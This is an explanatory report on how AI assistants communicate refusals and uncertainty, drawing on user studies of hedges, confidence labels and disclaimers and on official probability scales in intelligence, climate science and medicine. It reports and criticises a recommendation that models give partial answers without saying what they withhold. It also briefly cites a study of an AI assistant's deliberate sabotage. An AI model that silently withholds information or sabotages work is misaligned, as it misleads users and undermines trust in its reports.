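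Zheng and colleagues did not test what participants learned from the replies, so the ratings don't show whether participants understood that the system was holding something back. Someone who mistakes a vague reply for the limit of the system's knowledge might look elsewhere or conclude that nothing more is known. The experiment also doesn't show that participants preferred the partial replies because they hid the refusal. Unlike the flat refusals, the partial replies contained general information about the subject, which may account for their higher ratings. Comparing two copies of the same partial answer, one with an added sentence about what it leaves out, would settle this.

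Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance to keep users safe and engaged. In the form they tested, it conflicts with Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules against giving users less than they asked for without telling them. Those rules are the better basis for a convention. If a system gave a general answer and said what it had left out, users would still get the useful information and would at least know to look for the rest.

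Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether a refusal was justified. Participants preferred full compliance whether their imagined motive was innocent or malicious, and the motive explained almost none of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found a reply. Research by Pasch, cited by Nahar and colleagues, found that people also substantially penalized ethical refusals of real requests on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models' answers.

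These preferences can influence models, because developers often train models on people's ratings of their replies. Nahar and colleagues warn that this could teach a model to guess in cases where it should abstain. However, Zheng and colleagues also tested five reward models, the programs that score replies during training, and these often ranked partial compliance last. Several ranked flat refusals first for malicious requests, so they did not simply reproduce what users liked.

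### What models know and what people think they know

When a language model chooses an answer, it assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and these track its accuracy fairly well. Users don't normally see these probabilities, so they have to judge from the text how likely the answer is to be correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of the information in the probabilities is lost when users rely on the text.

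In one study, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 (an older Google model) and GPT-4o. The first two models had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Each participant read 40 answers with the model's explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

The first result measures discrimination, which is how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% for GPT-3.5, 75% for PaLM 2 and 78% for GPT-4o. The confidence of people who had read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59%, 60% and 59%, so most of what the models could have conveyed about their reliability did not reach readers.

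The second result concerns calibration. Steyvers and colleagues grouped answers by confidence, calculated the gap between average confidence and the percentage of right answers in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if a person gives 60 answers an average 90% chance of being right, and 60% of them are right, the gap is 30 points. If the same person gives another 40 answers an average chance of 50%, and half are right, the gap is zero. The calibration error is then 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 points.

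People's calibration error was much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions it was mainly due to overconfidence. The choice of questions probably exaggerated this. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions so that the models' confidence varied evenly from low to high, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who were used to better performance would have expected too much. Today's models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so the gap may have changed.

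In a second experiment, each answer opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or a close variant, and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. The opening words strongly affected belief, and people trusted the answer more when the wording was surer. Long explanations (about 115 words for GPT-3.5) also made people more confident in the answer than short ones (about 34 words), and short ones made them more confident than none. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Length is therefore an unintended signal of confidence, and two vendors could agree on the same hedge but still produce different levels of belief because one model writes more.

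Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the opening words to the model's internal confidence. They reanalysed the second experiment using only the judgements in which the wording happened to match, rather than building a system to match it. In that subset, user calibration and discrimination were both better than with ordinary explanations, for all three models. This is the best evidence here that wording can improve users' judgement, but the improvement depends on the vendor having a good internal measure of confidence.

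Matched wording improved participants' judgement, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model, even when they doubted it. A signal of doubt is more useful to someone who can consult another source, such as the daughter with the crushed tablets, who can ring a pharmacist.

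### When hedges cost people right answers

An earlier experiment did let people look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people in the United States answer eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group worked without AI. The other three saw responses based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023, four right and four wrong. One of these groups saw no hedges. In the second, half the responses began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and in the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they didn't indicate which responses were right.

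| Group | Right final answers | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% | – |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% | 3.25 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% | 2.91 |

First-person hedges raised the share of correct final answers by about nine percentage points compared with the system without hedges. Impersonal hedges produced a smaller gain that could be due to chance. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, but didn't change their opinion of its competence or honesty. A vendor that chose its wording to keep customers would therefore pick impersonal hedges, which did less to prevent mistakes. People without access to the AI did best of all, because it was wrong half the time.

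Among hedged responses alone, an impersonal hedge lowered the share of participants who answered correctly from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right, and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong. If *r* is the share of hedged answers that are right, the net effect in percentage points is (1 − *r*) × 15.2 − *r* × 11.7, which is positive only when *r* is below about 57%. The first-person hedge lowered the share by 3 to 4 points on right answers and raised it by about 8 on wrong ones, so its break-even point is around 70%.

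Beyond those points, a hedge causes more people to abandon right answers than it saves from wrong ones. The thresholds are rough, since they come from eight questions and an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error. They also rest on the assumption that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If acting on a wrong answer does more harm than doubting a right one, as with the tablets, hedging is still worthwhile at a higher *r*. But a system that says "I'm not sure" before answers that are nearly always right should generally make its users worse informed.

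Stronger expressions of doubt can stop almost everyone from relying on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how many people relied on answers that opened with different phrases. Only 4% did so after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", which makes the phrase nearly equivalent to an abstention. The figure was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that about 25 people judged each phrase and that the differences between similar phrases come from only a few people. The gap between doubtful and confident phrases is far too large for the small sample to matter.

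People also infer why a system is hedging. Of the 186 participants who saw hedges in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question, for example because it found conflicting information. The wording influenced their explanations. About 21% of those who read first-person hedges blamed the system's limits, compared with 7% of those who read impersonal ones. Readers of impersonal hedges were more likely to blame conflicting sources or a hard question. A convention that required either first-person or impersonal hedges would therefore influence what users think has gone wrong.

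Microsoft now lists first-person hedges in its design guidance as a way to reduce unjustified reliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and that teams should test them with their own users. Kim and colleagues advise regulators not to impose blanket requirements on how systems express uncertainty until there is more research. Their results support this caution, since two hedges with nearly the same meaning had different effects on both accuracy and willingness to use the system.

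### Confidence labels and more specific marks

A vendor can also show uncertainty outside the answer's text. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should I Trust This?* with 5,151 people in the United States who use AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had a label of high or low confidence, a more prominent bubble with the same message, or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others had source icons, with or without a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, and some had none of these.

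People who saw a signal of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those who saw a signal of low confidence rated it at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by the same small amount, so the signal influenced people about as much as the answer's actual accuracy did. The signal had a similar effect on right and wrong answers, so a low-confidence signal would lower people's belief in a right answer about as much as in a wrong one.

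These small effects may understate what labels can do, because each person saw one unfamiliar label once and had no chance to learn whether it was reliable. But in interviews with eight AI users, conducted before the experiment, people disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant, and practice might not resolve that. Some took it to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check again. Several switched between meanings during the same interview. Even if two vendors both displayed "85% confident", their users would not agree on what it meant.

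People's stated preferences are also an unreliable guide. Most interviewees preferred percentages to words because they seemed more exact, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust of any format. In a separate survey of 1,000 people, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health or medical advice. However, asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways they checked answers. They were more likely to search online or look at the sources it gave.

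Sources can reassure people who never open them. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, source icons led to higher initial trust than percentages, even though the icons also appeared under wrong answers. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 64% to 72% of participants said they had based an answer on their own reading of the linked pages, but they had clicked on a link in only 31% to 35% of cases, and some had read only the titles.

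Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, trust depended mainly on correctness, and the type of label no longer made a reliable difference. But trust fell further among people who had seen a high-confidence signal, by an average of 0.57 points compared with 0.41 for low confidence. The researchers therefore suggest that vendors lean towards caution. That would protect a vendor's reputation when its system is wrong, but labels that are too cautious also lead users to doubt right answers, and most users are never told which answers were right.

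A more specific signal may help people more than a general one. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of marking doubt in long answers. The simpler interface labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, called U-Lens, picked out particular details or relations between statements, ranked them, and explained what might be wrong and how to check it. Eighteen students used both interfaces to check an AI-written text before passing it to a teammate, and could check only five items.

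Participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on items that contained no error when they had sentence labels, and 0.13 when they had U-Lens. With U-Lens they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and found the work less demanding. Their judgements about the items they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with labels, a difference that could be chance in such a small group. The evidence that U-Lens helped people decide where to look is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved their judgements. U-Lens combined several features, and the experiment doesn't show which of them made the difference.

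Marking specific passages also has drawbacks. Six of the 18 participants said that following the marks broke up their reading or weakened their grasp of the whole text, and one admitted to reading the unmarked parts less carefully. If a system fails to mark an error, users may be less likely to find it than if there had been no marks. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced reliance on wrong answers but also led people to reject more right ones.

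### Disclaimers

Even a disclaimer that appears on every answer could make people more careful in general. Nahar and colleagues summarise earlier experiments, some of them their own, in which people rated false AI answers as less accurate than true ones, particularly when they were given a warning or web search results. This is more encouraging than one might expect from the small print in today's products, although a warning in an experiment is new to the people who read it.

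The experiment by Warren and colleagues gives indirect evidence about a more familiar notice, the advice to consult a healthcare professional. All of its medical answers ended with this advice, including those that recommended five times the correct starting dose. People rated medical answers as slightly less accurate than the others, at 3.60 compared with about 3.74. Either the advice or the subject could have made them wary, since no medical answer appeared without the advice. But the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers was not reliably larger for medicine than for plants or physics, so there is no sign that the advice helped people notice the dangerous dose.

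Some people treat a hedge as a disclaimer. A few participants in Kim and colleagues' study thought the system hedged to avoid responsibility if it was wrong, or because its makers did not allow it to give medical advice without a caveat. The researchers point out that hedges understood this way may do little to reduce unjustified reliance. Someone who thinks "I'm not sure" is there for legal reasons has no particular reason to doubt the answer that follows.

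## What do inconsistent signals cost?

When assistants use the same signal differently, people waste time checking answers they could have trusted, or act on answers they should have checked. How serious this problem is depends largely on whether people can learn for themselves how each assistant uses the signal. The evidence suggests that people learn little about an assistant's reliability unless they find out which of its answers were right.

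### One word, two meanings

Suppose assistants A and B both call some of their answers "likely". A is right 90% of the time when it uses the word, and B is right 60% of the time. Checking an answer takes the user 1 unit of effort and catches any error, while acting on a wrong answer leads to 5 units of effort. Relying on one of A's "likely" answers without checking therefore takes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units on average, which is less than a check. Relying on one of B's takes 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 units, which is more. The table shows the average effort of handling one answer from each assistant.

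| What the user does | Cost for A | Cost for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on A, checks B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Checks both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Relies on both | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Checks A, relies on B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

A user who thinks the word means the same from both assistants will expect answers marked with it to be right 75% of the time. At that rate, relying on an answer has an expected loss of 1.25, compared with 1.0 for checking it, so she checks everything and loses 2.0 per pair. The extra 0.5 comes from checking A's answers when she could have relied on them.

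A shared code could remove this waste. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile when an answer has less than an 80% chance of being right, so vendors might reserve "likely" for answers above that point, and B would need another word for its less reliable ones. Whether vendors could tie a word to a level of accuracy is a separate problem. But a user who has learned that B's "likely" answers are right less often than A's also loses only 1.5, even without a shared code. The case for a shared code is therefore strongest where users find it hard to learn each vendor's habits.

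The waste also depends on how people divide their questions between assistants. With an even split, it averages 0.25 units per answer. If nine in ten answers come from A, "likely" is right 87% of the time overall, so the same user relies on every answer. She loses 1 unit on each answer from B, an average of 0.1 units per answer across both assistants.

### How many people use several assistants?

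*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 people, reports that about half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) puts usage at 44% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot, 14% for Meta AI and less than 10% each for Grok, Claude and Character.ai. These shares add up to 116%, so chatbot users use more than two on average. In the same survey, six in ten adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, which come from whichever model the search engine uses.

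PYMNTS's trade-press article *The Battle for AI Isn't About Models. It's About Habits* describes ChatGPT as the main assistant in every group of users, with other models reserved for particular tasks. An average of two assistants per person therefore doesn't mean that people split their questions evenly. Inconsistency does less harm per answer to someone who relies mostly on one assistant.

Inconsistency also affects people who use one assistant at a time but later switch. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study in which Mark Egan and three other researchers used US card payments to show that customers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI often switch or cancel. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports that the biggest providers keep fewer than half of their subscribers for a year. Not everyone who leaves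 goes to a rival, and the 2.9% who pay may behave differently from those who don't. Still, someone who moves from A to B and keeps relying on "likely" will lose 2.0 per answer instead of 1.0 until she notices the difference.

### How hard are an assistant's habits to learn?

In principle, a careful user could learn the difference between A and B fairly quickly. If she checks ten "likely" answers from each and relies on any assistant that got at least eight right, she will wrongly distrust A about 7% of the time and wrongly trust B about 17% of the time. But she would need a separate tally for each signal, and perhaps for each subject, and few people keep such tallies.

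She also needs to know which answers were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Psychology students answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

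In the first experiment, students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the assistant changed the minds of 95% of students if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. The difference between 95% and 80% could be chance, so students had trouble detecting even a 50-point gap in accuracy after four conversations, and the gap between A and B is only 30 points. In the second experiment, students did not see the correct answers, and the three figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

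A third experiment randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. This time, the last question was one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had a conversation and received feedback, 67% gave in to an assistant that had always been right, and 21% gave in to one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

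Jones and colleagues also found that trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. A user who checks every answer gets feedback each time, but one who checks nothing gets it only when an error happens to surface. If she relies on both A and B and starts out trusting them, she may go on losing 2.5 per pair for a long time. The experiments may understate what people eventually learn, though, because real users have months rather than five short conversations, and most assistants aren't trying to persuade them of a set answer.

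An update can make what users have learned about a model's refusals obsolete. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o almost never gave a reason for refusing, whereas GPT-5.3 usually did, so a person who had stayed with OpenAI would have had to relearn how to read refusals. This shows how much refusals can change between versions, but not how often they do. Users may also miss a change that the developer doesn't announce.

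### Does distrust spread between systems?

People may also judge one assistant by another's mistakes. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants on how people generalise from failures in public services. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly home care fell from 56 hours to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely a different algorithm was to miscalculate in Kentucky, and the second group rated a different person. The average rating was 5.3 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person. Two similar studies, one with people who worked or had trained in technology, found gaps of about the same size.

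Longoni and colleagues trace the gap to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. The gap disappeared when they told participants that the algorithms doing this work had little in common. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, which describes four experiments with a similar result, points instead to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. If people generalise because AI systems seem alike, a common vocabulary could spread distrust further by making assistants sound more alike. It should make little difference if people generalise because they think AI can't learn.

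The news-story studies compared algorithms with people, but every participant read about a failure, so the studies don't show how much trust the failure itself destroyed. Participants also didn't use the systems. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, found that one AI assistant's deliberate sabotage at work lowered people's moral opinion of AIs in general, but people can think less of AIs morally and still rely on their answers. The most relevant result comes from earlier research that *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises. When people used several prediction algorithms, the poor performance of one made them less willing to use unrelated ones.

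If B's mistakes lead a user to believe that A is less than 80% accurate, she will start checking answers from A that she could have relied on. A's vendor then loses some of the benefit of building the more accurate system. Vendors of reliable assistants therefore have a commercial interest in their rivals' signals being accurate.

### The yellow wristband

In 2005, clinicians at a Pennsylvania hospital nearly failed to rescue a patient in cardiac arrest because the patient wore a yellow wristband, which in that hospital meant "do not resuscitate". The nurse who had put it on by mistake also worked at a nearby hospital, where yellow meant that staff should not draw blood from that arm or put a drip in it. Another clinician spotted the mistake, and the team resuscitated the patient. The state's patient safety authority reported the case in *Use of Color-Coded Patient Wristbands Creates Unnecessary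 Risk* (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, 2005).

The authority also surveyed the state's hospitals and surgical centres, and 139 replied. Of these, 21 used a wristband for "do not resuscitate". About half used blue, while others used purple, yellow, pink or red. At other facilities, blue could mean diabetes, a pacemaker or a risk of falling. One facility used pink to show a patient's blood type, and another used it for patients who must not receive blood products. Only 48% of the facilities with coloured bands printed text on every band.

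The nurse worked under both codes and still mixed them up. Learning two sets of habits is therefore not enough if people confuse them in use. In the example, a user who swaps A and B checks the reliable assistant and relies on the unreliable one, at a cost of 3.0. If she does this with one pair in three, her average cost is 2.0, which is no better than checking everything.

Agreeing on wristband colours took several years. A group of healthcare organisations in Pennsylvania, the Color of Safety Task Force, chose blue for "do not resuscitate". Relias Media's *Color wristband program seeks to reduce errors* explains that Arizona adopted a similar scheme but changed the colour to purple, because most hospitals in the region announce a cardiac arrest as "code blue". In the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Letters to the Editor* (2006), a safety director in Philadelphia warned that the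 state's hospitals might have to change again if a national standard used different colours. The American Hospital Association's *Implementing Standardized Colors for Patient Alert Wristbands* (2008) recommended purple for "do not resuscitate", red for allergies and yellow for a risk of falling.

Changing codes also risked confusion. The association advised hospitals with clashing colours to stop using them for about six months before adopting the new ones. Even so, *Do Community Wristbands Present a Patient Safety Risk?* (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, 2009) describes reports of clinicians applying leftover bands after their hospitals switched to the task force's colours.

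The American Hospital Association says staff in states with common wristband colours reported less confusion. But County Health Rankings' research review, *Hospital wristband color standardization*, found insufficient evidence to determine whether the change improved patient safety. At least 20 states were using the association's colours by 2023, but codes still vary between hospitals. There is good evidence here that clashing codes can put lives at risk, though the evidence that a common code prevents harm is weak.

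The wristband comparison also fits some AI signals better than others. A patient's resuscitation status is on the chart, so two hospitals that agree on purple can both use it correctly, but two vendors that agree on "likely" may still have models with different accuracy. The reason for a refusal is closer to the wristband, since a vendor can at least know whether its own rule blocked a request. Hospital staff can also check a band against the chart, as the association tells them to, while a chatbot's user often has no such record to check.

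### What inconsistency costs developers

Inconsistent signals create extra programming work for developers and break their products. Google offers an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a program written for OpenAI's models can also use Gemini. OpenAI's format includes a field for the text of a refusal, which is "null" (empty) when the model hasn't refused.

A developer reported that Google's interface rejected this empty value, in a Google forum post titled *OpenAI Compatibility API does not support message.refusal field set to null*. A program has to send the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message. In the developer's test, Gemini answered the first message normally. OpenAI's Java library then added that answer to the conversation with its empty refusal field, and Google's interface returned an error instead of a second answer, even though Gemini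 had not refused anything.

Once the developer knows the cause, they can easily fix the problem by deleting the field or filling it with empty text. Forum replies suggested workarounds and ended by saying that the responsible team had the feedback. The developer objected that every user of the standard library would otherwise need the same special handling.

If 100 applications each make such repairs for six vendors' refusal formats, developers must write and maintain 600 pieces of code. With a common format, each application and each vendor needs one, for a total of 106. Shared libraries already reduce the real number, because many applications can use one team's translation. But a translation can't supply information that the vendor never sent. If one vendor reports why its model declined and another reports only that it did, the application can't give both sets of users the same guidance.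 Copying a rival's format doesn't guarantee that the details will match, as Google's attempt at a compatible interface shows.

### When differences help

Differences in wording can help users tell assistants apart. If assistant A says "likely" and assistant B says "I think", a user has to learn two terms, but she is less likely to judge B's answers by A's record. A convention that standardized vocabulary but left accuracy to each vendor would remove that safeguard. It could also make assistants seem more alike, and Longoni and colleagues attribute the spread of distrust to the belief that they are.

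This argument is weaker for people who don't know which model they are using, such as readers of search summaries or customers using a shop's assistant. They can't connect a distinctive phrase with a record of accuracy. It is also weaker for refusals, where an unfamiliar phrase may leave the user unable to tell whether the system is following a rule or doesn't know the answer.

Competition might improve signals without a shared convention. Subscribers leave readily, so a vendor that found a better way to show doubt could win customers, and rivals could copy it. A convention adopted today might discourage such attempts. But competition rewards what customers notice and like, and the experiments on refusals and hedges showed that this does not always keep them from mistakes. Without feedback, the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues relied on a consistently wrong assistant as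 much as on a consistently right one, so they would have had little reason to switch. Businesses that test assistants on questions with known answers get that feedback, so competition for these customers is more likely to favour accurate signals.

None of these experiments varied how consistent signals were across AI vendors. Jones and colleagues gave each participant a single assistant, and Longoni and colleagues varied whether the failure was an algorithm's or a person's. A direct test would give each participant two assistants of unequal accuracy and assign participants to one of three groups. In the first group, both assistants would use "likely" but with different meanings. In the second, each assistant would have its own vocabulary, and in the third, they would share a vocabulary with fixed meanings. If participants who received feedback did as well in the second group as in the third,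 separate vocabularies would provide most of the benefit of a shared one.

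## Have fixed meanings for probability words worked elsewhere?

Intelligence agencies, climate scientists and medicines regulators have all given probability words official meanings, but most readers still understand the words differently. Printing a number beside the word helps, but even then only 40% of readers in the largest experiment understood the words as intended.

### Sherman Kent's odds table

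In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states was a "serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed to the same phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

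Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to give probability words fixed meanings. They began by attaching odds to 11 phrases, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support or readers could detect. They then started from the numbers instead and used five bands: "almost certain" for about 93%, "probable" for 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for 30% and "almost certainly not" for 7%. The margins ranged from 5 to 12 percentage points. They kept "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and they ruled out variants such as "serious possibility".

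The table never became a rule. Some colleagues, whom Kent calls the "poets", wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" for their shades of meaning. They also argued that many readers would miss the exact meaning anyway, and Kent admitted this. The list of synonyms kept growing, partly because nobody could stop the head of the CIA from writing his own phrase into a draft. Other specialists already had their own codes. Photo interpreters used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable", and "probable" for what he called "almost certain".

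Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion to Kent's essay, surveyed how people in the field used such terms. They generally agreed on "probable" and a few equivalents but disagreed about much of the rest. According to a history published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976.

According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of September 11, 2001 and a flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes led Congress to demand reviews of how analysts express uncertainty. An official standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), followed in 2007. The edition that replaced it, *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), assigns a percentage range to each of seven probability terms.

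### Three official scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has a similar scale. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out its terms. Europe also has official words for how often a medicine causes a side effect. In *Adverse Drug Reactions in Summaries of Product Characteristics and Patient Information Leaflets*, the Croatian medicines regulator, HALMED, traces these words to an international working group. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) includes them in its templates.

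| US intelligence (ICD 203) | IPCC | European side-effect terms |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% | Very common: 10% or more |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% | Common: 1% to under 10% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% | Uncommon: 0.1% to under 1% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% | Rare: 0.01% to under 0.1% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% | Very rare: under 0.01% |
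| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% | Not known: no estimate possible |
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | – |

Intelligence analysts call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's bands also overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". A "common" side effect affects between 1% and 10% of patients, a chance that the IPCC would call "very unlikely". A chatbot that summarises a climate report and then a medicine leaflet could repeat both sets of official terms in one conversation without defining either.

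These differences would affect which answers a user should check. In the earlier example of assistants A and B, checking an answer was worthwhile when its chance of being right was below 80%. Under ICD 203's definition, the user should check essentially every "likely" answer. Under the IPCC's definition, she couldn't decide from the word alone.

Both ICD 203 and the IPCC's guidance separate the chance of an event from the strength of the evidence. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence. A chatbot would need a similar distinction, because "likely" describes the chance of a side effect in "this medicine is likely to cause nausea" but the chance that the answer is right in "you can likely crush these tablets". The European scale and the IPCC's guidance also distinguish a lack of knowledge from a middling probability.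 The European scale has a "not known" category, and IPCC authors may not write "about as likely as not" when they lack knowledge.

Official status doesn't guarantee that people use a scale. ICD 203 requires agencies to train analysts every year and to review their work, but a writer in The Cipher Brief recalls that, of thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage used its framework. That is one person's recollection. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 27 studies, reports firmer evidence from Europe, where an audit of 100 medicine leaflets found that only 66% of frequently dispensed products used the recommended format for side-effect risks.

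### How people read the IPCC's terms

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the IPCC's terms on 223 people from a university community in Illinois. Participants read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probability each was meant to convey, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the words. A second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

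Access to the table helped only a little. Budescu and colleagues measured how often a participant's lowest and highest values both fell inside the official band. For the four main terms, this happened for 6.1% of ranges without the table and 13.5% with it. Ordinary readers would probably do worse, since they have to find the definitions themselves.

Participants also tended to choose numbers closer to the middle of the scale than the official meanings. In one sentence about past temperatures, a quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, although it officially means above 90%. Without numbers beside the words, the median for "very unlikely" was 33% instead of under 10%. The results for negative terms are less reliable, however, because three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative. In one, it was unlikely that future cyclones would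 not become more intense. Anyone who lost track of the negatives could have given a number at the wrong end of the scale.

Budescu later led a much larger study, published in 2014, with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Half saw the IPCC's terms alone, and half saw them with the official numbers in brackets. Verma, Howgego and Padma report for the news site SciDev.Net that 27% of the first group understood the terms as the IPCC meant them, compared with 40% of the second. According to Fordham University, where Budescu worked, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that the average reading of "very unlikely" was 41%.

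N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of the IPCC's summaries, saw no need for change. He told Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had seriously objected. But a lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding. Kent's board members didn't object to "serious possibility" either, because each assumed the others meant the same thing by it.

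### "Common" side effects

People misread the European terms by a wider margin. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten trials by British researchers. Participants read a short leaflet about a medicine that gave the frequency of side effects either in the official words or in numbers. Compared with numbers, the words raised the average estimate of that frequency by about 32 percentage points for "very common", 35 for "common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare".

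In one trial that Yang and colleagues describe, 120 people who took statins, which lower cholesterol, estimated the risk of side effects. People who saw the word "common" gave an average estimate of 34.2%, compared with 8.1% for those who saw the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% with the word and 2.1% with the number. Since "rare" means fewer than 1 patient in 1,000, even the average estimate from people who saw the number was at least 20 times too high.

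In the trials that Büchter and colleagues combined, people who saw numbers also said they were more willing to take the medicine, by 0.9 points on a six-point scale for "common" side effects and 0.4 for "rare" ones. However, nearly all the participants were imagining that they needed the medicine. The wider research has the same weakness. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 33 studies, of which only 14 included actual patients, mostly in hypothetical scenarios. Yang and colleagues found no study that directly showed that better leaflets reduced medication errors or harm.

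People also depart from the official scale when they choose the words themselves. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, participants picked a European term for each of several frequencies. For 1 in 200, officially "uncommon", 29% chose that word and 45% chose "common". For 1 in 4,000, officially "rare", 24% chose "rare" and 34% chose "uncommon". A language model that learned these words from ordinary writing may well make the same substitutions unless its vendor trains it not to.

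The European terms probably do worse than the IPCC's because their definitions are further from everyday usage. Few people would call a side effect common if it happened to 2% of patients. But when readers in the Illinois experiment were given no numbers, their median reading of "likely" was 67%, just inside the IPCC's band.

### Why a published definition changes so little

Readers rarely see a reason to look up a probability word they use every day, because they assume that everyone understands it as they do. Budescu and colleagues call this assumption an "illusion of communication." Even readers who have seen the definition tend to keep their own sense of the word, as the group with the table did.

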